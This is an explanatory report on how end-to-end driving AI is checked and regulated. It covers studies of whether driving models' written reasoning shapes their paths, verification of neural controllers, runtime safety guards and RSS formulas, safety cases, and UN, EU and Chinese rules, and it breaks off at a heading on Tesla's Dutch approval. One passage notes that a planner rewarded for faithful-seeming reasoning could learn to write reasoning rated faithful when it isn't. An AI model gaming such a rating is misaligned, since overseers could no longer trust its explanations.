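A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces text and a driving path. NVIDIA's open model Alpamayo first writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", then generates the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. But *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that generates the path can draw on the images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reasoning. It could therefore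 generate a path without relying on the sentence.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing data on the car's own motion and its route caused large drops. This compares models trained in different ways, so it can't show whether one particular model uses what it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that directly. They left the images alone, edited the model's own sentence and let the model generate a new path. They then subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused. These are the average shifts of the path, in metres:

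| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION (on a different dataset) | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 drove almost the same path without any text, but changing the decision stated in the text moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the average shift is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison sets a high bar, and 2.1 metres is more than half the width of a 3.5-metre lane. The text seems to be one of several influences on this model's path, which is a problem for safety because the text doesn't fully explain the path, but an error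 in it can still make the path unsafe.

They also checked whether the path matched the direction stated in the text when the text was left unedited. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. Some of the mismatches may come from measuring only the end of the path, since a car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane by then. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though changing its text had little effect on the path. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, which probably shapes both the text and the path, so its explanation can be accurate without having caused the path.

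When the researchers erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new text stopped mentioning it. This is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene matter. For example, at a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk doesn't affect the self-driving car yet but would if they stepped out, while a vehicle parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths. A language model drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers had to correct them in 46% of the scenes, so some wrong labels probably remain.

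Developers can try to correct the problem through training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained with rewards for an accurate path, the right format and reasoning that a second model, Pinocchio, rates as faithful. Manalu and colleagues' results give this approach some support. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more consistently to changes of meaning than the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, which was not. But its paths matched the stated direction no more often. A planner could also learn to write reasoning that is rated as faithful when it isn't, so the editing and erasing tests remain necessary after such training.

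### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification tries to prove a property for a set of inputs at once. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines the task as showing that the network's output lies in a set A for every input in a set X.

Take a made-up network with one input, the fog strength s from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

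h₁ = max(0, 2s)

h₂ = max(0, 2s − 1)

Its steering error in degrees is

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The error is zero in clear air (s = 0) and in full fog (s = 1), but not in between. To prove that the error never exceeds 1.5 degrees, a verifier passes a range of inputs through the network instead of a single value:

| Fog strength | h₁ | h₂ | Guaranteed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 in one step | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
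| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |

The first row is too loose because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which never occur together. Four smaller steps are enough for the proof. The true maximum is 1 degree, at half-strength fog. The calculated range can be wider than the real one but never narrower, so a network that passes is safe in this respect, and one that fails may still be.

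Ghalan and colleagues used a refined version of this calculation, with 16 steps per camera position, on networks of 5,152 to 101,888 neurons. Excluding the clear-weather cases, where there is nothing to prove, its result matched the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, a network held its lane in fog and at night but failed the calculation. The calculation allowed the strength of the disturbance to change at every camera position in whatever way pushed the steering furthest off course, which real weather doesn't do.

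The verified networks were small copies of a larger "teacher" network, which the team did not try to verify. By comparison, the largest version of Alpamayo-R1 has 7 billion parameters.

Most verification research is narrower still and covers only small changes to individual pixels. A typical proof might show that the steering stays almost the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A pedestrian in a dark coat who appears in front of a white van changes thousands of pixels by perhaps 0.8, so the proof doesn't cover that image. If the verifier raised the limit to 0.8, the proof would have to cover nearly every possible image, including many that no camera could produce. The output should also change when a pedestrian appears, so a proof that it stays the same would reveal a fault.

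Rules are much easier to verify than networks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars following one set of distance and braking rules never collide in the lengthwise direction. The proof also holds for the code compiled from those rules. Engineers can run such rules in a separate component alongside the learned policy.

### Checking a path before the car follows it

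For the pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, one cycle of a runtime guard could go like this:

1. The policy proposes a path for the next few seconds, on which the car passes the van without slowing down.
2. The guard gets the positions of nearby road users from its own perception system, which reports a person two metres to the right of the path, walking left at 1.4 metres per second.
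3. It projects both movements forward. The person reaches the car's path after 1.4 seconds and the car reaches the same spot after 1.8, so they may collide.
4. It also checks whether the path stays on the road and whether the car can physically follow it.
5. If everything passes, the car follows the path. Otherwise the guard alters it, for instance by keeping the steering and lowering the speed, or switches to a fallback such as a full stop in the lane.
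6. The cycle starts again a fraction of a second later with a new path.

With half a second to respond and braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 13 metres.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of adding a rule-based fallback to a learned planner in simulation. Collisions fell by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. Collisions stayed close to zero whether or not the planner was mature. This supports Zhao and colleagues' idea that a fixed monitor could keep the failure rate steady through retraining.

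### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for such a guard are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from the fact that no car can rule out every crash, since a car boxed in on a highway can't prevent another car from swerving into it. RSS is meant only to ensure that the automated car never causes a crash. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

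For the first rule, the minimum distance between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed w is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where ρ is the rear car's response time, a the hardest it might accelerate during that time, b the braking it guarantees afterwards and B the hardest the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

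d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

which is a gap of two seconds. If the distance falls below this, the rear car must start braking by at least b within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again.

The minimum distance depends heavily on b. It is 22 metres when b is 6 metres per second squared and under 13 metres when b is 8. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, and Mobileye wants regulators to help set the parameters. The guarantee also fails if one of its assumptions is false. For example, a front car that runs into a stationary truck stops far more abruptly than it could by braking.

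### Mobileye's guardian and NVIDIA's second stack

Mobileye uses an arrangement it calls Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The primary and the fallback are both self-driving systems that can propose a path. The guardian only checks whether the primary's path is valid, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback's. Mobileye developed this because majority voting doesn't work for every decision. Three sensors can vote on whether to brake, but three estimates of where the lane runs may all differ, leaving no majority.

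Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each of the three fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the combination fails with a probability of the order of ε². The combination fails in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its path.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian notices, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway, and the fallback is wrong.

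Each has a probability of about ε², so the total is about 3ε², or 3 in a million if ε is one in 1,000. This assumes the fallback is as reliable as the primary. If the fallback fails one time in ten, the total rises to about 200 in a million, which removes most of the benefit.

According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company's newest AI, a vision-language model, advises the planner on complicated scenes but outputs no path, while a faster system under formal safety layers handles safety-critical control.

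In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs a conventional safety stack that can take over from the learned one. TechInformed quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Waymo (2026) calls its own AI-based checking layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation, but no proof like the one for RSS is available for that layer.

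### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Huang's evaluator has to detect when the learned policy faces a situation it cannot handle. Engineers can run several versions of a network and measure how much their paths differ, or compare the current image with the training data and raise an alarm if they differ too much. But networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and distance from the training data does not reliably indicate danger. In Ghalan and colleagues' low-sun test, the clear-trained network's steering drifted furthest at 60% strength. A detector set to react at 80% would have raised the alarm for less harmful images and missed the worst ones.

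False alarms are the other difficulty. A detector that checks ten images per second and wrongly raises the alarm on one in a million will give a false alarm about every 28 hours. If the policy meets a truly dangerous unfamiliar scene once in 10,000 hours, the car will have about 360 false alarms for every real one, even if the detector never misses a dangerous scene. A warning that the cameras can't see properly is a more limited version of the same function, and NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's works.

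### Two channels and a shared cause

The case for a second channel usually includes a multiplication. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or one joint failure in 100 million hours. Human drivers, by the same source's estimate, cause an injury about once in 50,000 hours.

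Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both at once, such as low sun, a wrong map or a kind of object missing from both training sets. With λ as the failure rate of one channel, the joint rate is

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million |
| 1% | 990,000 |
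| 10% | 100,000 |

If just 1% of failures have a shared cause, the two channels fail together a hundred times as often as the product of their failure probabilities would predict. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of improving each channel. If both channels became ten times more reliable, coinciding independent failures would become a hundred times rarer, but joint failures at β = 1% would become only about ten times rarer.

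For this reason, Mobileye separates its perception into a camera-only system and a radar and lidar system, and multiplies the probabilities that each misses a critical object. Different sensors surely share fewer failures than two copies of one network, but it is hard to show how few. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 0.1%, a developer must, by the rule of three, examine 3,000 failures of one channel and find none in which the other also failed. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving, as many as testing the joint failure rate directly.

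Mobileye replies that perception can be tested offline on recordings, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* estimates that about 100,000 hours of them are needed for a target of one death in a billion hours. Using recordings makes each hour of testing cheaper, but the total is this low only if the subsystems are assumed to be independent, or nearly so.

### Blind guards, false alarms and social driving

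A guard can't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected, so a developer who replaced the old perception program with a single network has to build perception again for the guard. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates from German highway data that a car needs a perception error rate below one in 100,000 to go a million hours between collisions. Mobileye argues that perception is the part engineers know how to test, because either there was a car ahead or there wasn't, and they can count the misses. That is a good reply, but building perception separately brings back part of the modular design, along with its limits.

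Guards can also cause accidents by braking needlessly. Suppose a guard brakes hard for no reason at 72 km/h with another car 20 metres behind. Drivers take roughly 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise, according to research that Ghalan and colleagues cite, and in that time the second car covers 30 metres. If both cars brake equally hard, they collide. In simulations for *The Safety Shell* (2023), an RSS guard braked at 8 metres per second squared, and the car could not continue when an object stayed in front of it. Adding sensors can make needless braking three times as common if any one of three sensors can trigger it, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports. A guard that hands over to another full driving system avoids some of these problems, because a false alarm then leads to a different path instead of an emergency stop.

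Rules also fit badly with the compromises that driving requires. A car with the response time and brakes from the pedestrian example can't exceed 21 km/h if it must be sure of stopping for a child who runs out 5 metres ahead. Mobileye concedes that nobody drives that slowly past every row of parked cars and that doing so would block traffic. RSS therefore has to assume a "reasonable" worst case, which requires someone to decide how fast a child might run. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would likewise forbid the sensible way around Elluswamy's puddle.

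Defenders answer that the guard only has to block dangerous actions and can leave negotiation with other drivers to the learned policy. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz add that a network trained by imitation learns to roll through stop signs because most drivers do, and that a written rule can overrule it. This works for stop signs because the law is clear. But in a tight merge, a cautious guard leaves the car waiting at the end of the ramp, while a permissive one allows nearly everything the policy proposes.

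## The safety case and the UN regulation built on it

Scenario tests, mileage, crash rates and guards each support a different, limited claim about a car. To argue from them that the car is safe enough, a developer writes a safety case, which joins claims, arguments and evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were writing safety cases long before self-driving cars were sold. Under the UN's new rules for automated driving, authorities will mainly judge the safety case.

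A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car yields to pedestrians". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a test log. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to neglect. A log of 500 successful tests supports the claim about pedestrians only if the tests resemble the encounters the car will have on the road, and someone has to explain why they do.

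### A fragment about pedestrians

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless cars on city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. The cars use an end-to-end policy with a runtime guard. One claim in the safety case is that, within this ODD, the car yields to pedestrians at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The developer breaks it down into smaller claims (all figures are invented):

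| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the kinds of pedestrian encounter that matter | Driving logs, crash records, hazard analysis | The labels treat people with and without umbrellas as one kind, but the network doesn't |
| The policy yields in each known kind | Repeated runs on a track and in simulation, plus a search for failures | A pass does not carry over to slightly different images |
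| The simulator is accurate enough for these tests | Pairs of real and simulated drives | No pair includes an emergency swerve |
| In ordinary traffic, the policy fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters | 300,000 recorded encounters without a failure | A safety driver braked before the policy could fail |
| When the policy fails, the guard brakes | Tests in which engineers feed the guard dangerous paths | The guard overlooks the same pedestrians as the policy |
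| The evidence applies to the network in the car | Version records, repeated tests after retraining | Retraining changed something the repeated tests don't cover |

These claims combine into roughly the following argument. The tests show that the policy yields in the situations the team knows about. The encounters in ordinary traffic put an upper bound on its overall failure rate, including failures in situations nobody thought of. The guard catches some of the remaining failures, and the version records show that all of this applies to the software that carries passengers.

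Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters, meaning specific reasons why a claim may be false or the evidence for it irrelevant. Suppose an assessor reviews the 300,000 encounters and finds that the safety driver braked in 12 of them. The developer simulates those 12 without the braking and concludes that the car would have failed to yield in two. With two failures, the 95% bound rises from 3 / 300,000, or one in 100,000, to 6.3 / 300,000, or about one in 48,000, and the evidence no longer supports the claim as written. The developer can improve the policy, collect more encounters or weaken the claim, but a weaker claim may no longer support the one above it.

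The doubt about the guard could weaken the safety case more, because the guard and the policy may fail together. If the guard misses 1% of all pedestrians but 30% of those the policy has failed to yield to, both fail in one encounter in 330,000, rather than the one in 10 million expected if their failures were independent.

A long safety case isn't necessarily a strong one, because small doubts add up. If a claim depends on six others and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the doubt about that claim can be as high as 30%. Such percentages are hard to justify, since nobody can measure how sure an assessor should be that a list of encounters is complete.

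An end-to-end policy has no separate perception program for the developer to make claims about, so more of the safety case depends on whole-vehicle tests and mileage.

### UL 4600 and the cases developers publish

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it sets no pass mark or fixed list of tests. It has long lists of topics that the developer must either address in the safety case or justify leaving out. For example, the developer of an end-to-end policy can't omit how it chose its training data without explaining why. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the car is in service.

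The truck developer Aurora published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Below it are claims that the vehicle drives well in normal conditions, copes with faults and withstands misuse, and that the company keeps fixing safety problems and deserves trust. Aurora divided these into many smaller claims but did not publish the evidence for them. Waymo described its approach in 2023, including how it sets acceptance criteria for different hazards and checks each release against them. Outsiders can use such documents to judge whether a company's approach is sensible, but they can't check whether the evidence supports its claims.

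The wording of the top claim also matters. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians a year, and a new system would kill one occupant and four pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrian deaths would double. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total isn't enough, and that developers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a human. A safety case that claims only fewer deaths overall would not address either problem.

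### What the UN texts require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, has produced UN Regulation No 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No 26, which have closely matched technical requirements. Both cover automated driving systems from Level 3 upwards. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

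Two law firms have published guides to the drafts. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers the January version of the GTR, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) covers both texts as they stood in May. The main parts are these:

| Part | What the manufacturer does | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Documents how it manages safety from development until after deployment, with regular independent audits | Examine the system and the audits |
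| Safety case | Argues that the car is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD | Review the case and ask for demonstrations |
| Tests | Combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and shows that its simulator is credible | Audit the choice of scenarios and require more tests |
| In-service monitoring | Watches how the cars perform, investigates incidents and reports them | Use the reports to check continued compliance |
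| Data storage | Fits a recorder that protects safety data from manipulation | Read the data in a standard format |

Under Regulation 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The reviewer may be another assessor under the GTR, depending on the country.

Both texts also set requirements for how the car behaves. In the draft that Sidley quotes, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving. If the system can't avoid a collision, it must aim to make the collision less severe. The GTR sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements. No finite set of tests can show that a car will never cause a collision, so in practice the manufacturer argues that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable", and the authority decides whether it agrees.

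The requirement to detect objects is hard to verify for a single network that outputs only steering and acceleration. Without an object list, the manufacturer can show detection only through the car's behaviour. If the car brakes when a pedestrian is ahead, it has presumably detected something, but it may have reacted to a nearby van instead of the pedestrian.

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's summary, adds that systems cannot rely on learning that modifies the software as the car drives. This helps the safety case because the network on the road stays the same as the tested one until the next release.

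### The competent and careful driver

The UN texts set the safety standard by reference to a hypothetical human driver instead of a number. Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on the safety principles for self-driving cars in Great Britain. British law uses nearly the same phrase.

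The department says this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. When an earlier British government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents to a later call for evidence replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the standard they prefer, "careful and competent", which members of the public in the department's workshops often found somewhat ambiguous.

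The forum is also writing guidance to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts. GlobalAutoRegs describes this guidance as adding no new obligations. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage on the competent and careful driver, under which manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the car with a reference driver, define careful driving through behaviours, or combine approaches, and no single approach is presumed better.

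The choice can decide whether a car meets the standard. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. If the manufacturer models its reference driver only from the moment the pedestrian appears, an automated car that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h is as good as that driver. But a careful driver might already have slowed to 30 km/h beside the parked vans, and would then stop in 17 metres. If the manufacturer counts slowing down near hidden spaces as part of careful driving, its car would have to avoid the collision.

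A manufacturer can't use crash statistics to show that its system is safer than a careful driver, because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone. The Department for Transport takes Waymo's record as a sign that current robotaxis do better than the average driver. It says more cautiously that Waymo's model of an ideal, attentive driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

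Leaving the method open makes sense because a robot shuttle on a campus and a truck on a motorway need different comparisons. But a manufacturer can then pick the comparison that favours its car, and the authority has to notice if a stricter one would have given a different result.

### Legal status

The GTR is a template under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation must recognise one another's approvals.

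The GTR is final. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum established it on 24 June 2026 by a consensus vote of twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation 185 is still a draft, although the forum voted for it in the same week. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It enters into force on the day it is adopted, which will be the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country that objects, or that gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, will not be bound by it then.

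*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure. The forum plans to adopt the guidance document in March 2027, so authorities could receive their first applications before it is final.

### Where the EU and China are more specific

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs or in car parks. It too requires a safety management system, credible simulation and in-service reporting. Applicants must also outline the software architecture, for instance in a block diagram. For a system built as a single network, that diagram would have little more than one block.

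Unlike the UN texts, the EU regulation also includes numbers for particular situations:

- At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h.
- If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.
- If another vehicle or a cyclist cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a limit that depends on speed.

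The limits for cutting in match the formula

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the braking (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full strength. For a difference of 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, that gives

11.1 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.18 seconds

An authority can test this on a track and get a clear answer. But fixed limits can also be too lenient. The pedestrian behind the van is hidden at first, so a car doing 40 km/h would meet the requirement for hidden pedestrians even if it hit this one at 20 km/h. A car that responds in half a second and brakes hard would stop about 7 metres before reaching the pedestrian. The EU regulation therefore adds a general requirement to be free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle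 poses in comparable situations. This is arguably a lower standard than the competent and careful driver.

Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria. A footnote in Annex II gives an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, but the rate is described as one that "could be considered", and manufacturers may use other metrics. The footnote still stands because the March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, does not change Annex II.

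By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's entire driverless record up to June 2026. No manufacturer could collect this evidence before its first sale. This is the best defence of the UN's decision to set no number, since an authority could not test a limit on deaths before approval. A published number would still be useful afterwards, because the authority would know in advance what record should make it withdraw an approval.

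The same amendment adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a car park. The car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses its path. The Commission can demand more here because the speeds are low and the environment is limited.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to how a draft of the EU rules let manufacturers choose accident data. If a manufacturer used national averages that were decades old, a new service could meet its acceptance criteria and still be more dangerous than current traffic. ETSC wants recent data for the specific area and service, and a target above the current level of safety.

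China has gone further than the GTR. In January its representative told the forum that the national rules would build on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions. China published them on 30 July 2026 as a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. For example, if the person who should take over from a Level 3 system doesn't respond, the system must be able to change lanes as part of bringing the car to a safe stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard will apply to new Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

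### How the forum treats end-to-end systems

A type-approval authority would assess an end-to-end system under the same general requirements as a modular one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes abstracts of the working papers, the forum has listed "end-to-end AI ADS" as a topic for the second phase of its work, along with software updates and the drafting of the text. The group responsible is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

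In October, Japan presented a paper on how to approach end-to-end systems. In it, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, but raises three concerns: authorities have limited insight into how the network reaches a decision, results may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

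All three concerns affect the pedestrian fragment. If an assessor can't see why the car braked in one test, it is harder to infer what it will do in the next. If a repeated test gives a different result, a single pass is weak evidence. And if investigators can't find the cause of a failure, the developer can't show that retraining has removed it.

Japan's second step may conflict with the group's proposed mandate, which calls for performance-based, technology-neutral requirements, because a rule that applies only to end-to-end systems would not be neutral. The group could avoid the conflict by writing rules about properties, such as requiring manufacturers to be able to reproduce any failure to a stated degree. Such a rule would apply to every design but would be hardest to meet with a single network.

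The Netherlands has proposed adding an AI management system to the existing management systems for safety, cyber security and software updates. The manufacturer would document how it handles training data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. The proposal is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update.

The proposal is attractive because developers retrain their networks far more often than an authority could repeat a full assessment. But the authority would have to trust the process that produces the networks instead of examining each one. A well-run company can still release a network that has become worse at yielding to pedestrians if its regression tests miss the change. The proposal would be stronger if it required a new review whenever key test results changed by more than a stated amount.

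A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft lists end-to-end systems among the uses of AI. The group plans to submit the document to the forum in June 2027.

### Persuasive cases and missing evidence

Critics of safety cases object that a manufacturer starts with the conclusion and writes towards it. It can describe its processes at length, present thousands of successful tests and say little about what it didn't test. The authority receives a well-organised document of several hundred pages and may lack the staff or data to find what is missing. In the pedestrian fragment, the developer could leave out the comparison between simulated and real drives, and the remaining claims would still seem convincing.

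In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The safety case's writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent these failings.

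One reply is that the UN texts don't rely on the document alone. The authority can audit the manufacturer, demand raw data and run its own tests. Suppose it picks 50 scenarios at random from the thousands that the manufacturer says the car can handle. If the car actually fails 5% of them, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

If the system fails in one situation in a thousand, the spot checks have only a 5% chance of finding a failure. They can therefore expose a safety case that is badly wrong, but they are likely to miss the rare failures that matter most in a car that usually drives well.

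The audit also depends on clear instructions. In September the United Kingdom gave the forum a list of inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The second-phase group can fix these, but until then two authorities may check different things. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a car approved by the less thorough authority could also be driven in the other's country. The forum has set up a workshop, which first met in October, where authorities can compare how they apply the rules.

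Some evidence may also be outside the manufacturer's control. The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have examined whether a supplier should be able to get separate approval for a driving system it sells to several carmakers. Separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for each vehicle type, but they warn that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

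Another reply is to make the developer list defeaters, which are doubts about each claim, and show how it dealt with them. A missing comparison between simulator and road then appears as an open question. An assessor can more easily check whether the developer has answered a stated doubt than spot an omission in a confident text. The topic lists in UL 4600 also help expose omissions, because they come from people outside the company. But a developer can answer the easy doubts thoroughly and phrase the hard ones so that they look settled, and nobody can list every possible doubt, just as nobody can list every situation on the road. Defeaters work best when someone with no stake in the release writes some of them.

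In-service monitoring can correct a mistaken safety case. Suppose the developer claims that the car brakes late for a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000, and the fleet has 200,000 encounters a month. The authority should then expect no more than about 20 late brakings a month. If it sees 35 in one month, the claim looks false, because the probability of 35 or more at the claimed rate is about 0.15%.

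Rare harm takes much longer to detect. If the developer claims at most one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million encounters and the true rate is ten times higher, the same fleet will have its first collision after five months on average. A pedestrian will have been hit by then, and one collision would not prove the claim wrong. The forum is therefore interested in leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before a crash. In October the European Commission presented a test of two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

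These scores are useful, but they come from human drivers, and a network may crash without the same warning signs. The manufacturer also collects the data and decides which events are relevant enough to investigate, so monitoring can have the same gaps as the original safety case. An authority can limit this by fixing the indicators and thresholds before approval, and by comparing the manufacturer's reports with police and insurance records.

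## The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first European authority to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. RDW had to decide before any owner could switch the system on. Because RDW couldn't check the network part by part, it relied on whole-vehicle tests, driving data and the presence of a driver.

FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the UN's new rules for driverless systems don't apply. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible. According to RDW, sensors monitor whether the driver is watching the road and has hands available to take over. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and then temporarily loses access to the system. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) adds that the car makes a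 controlled stop if the driver never responds, and that drivers must complete a tutorial and a quiz before first use.

### An exemption for new technology

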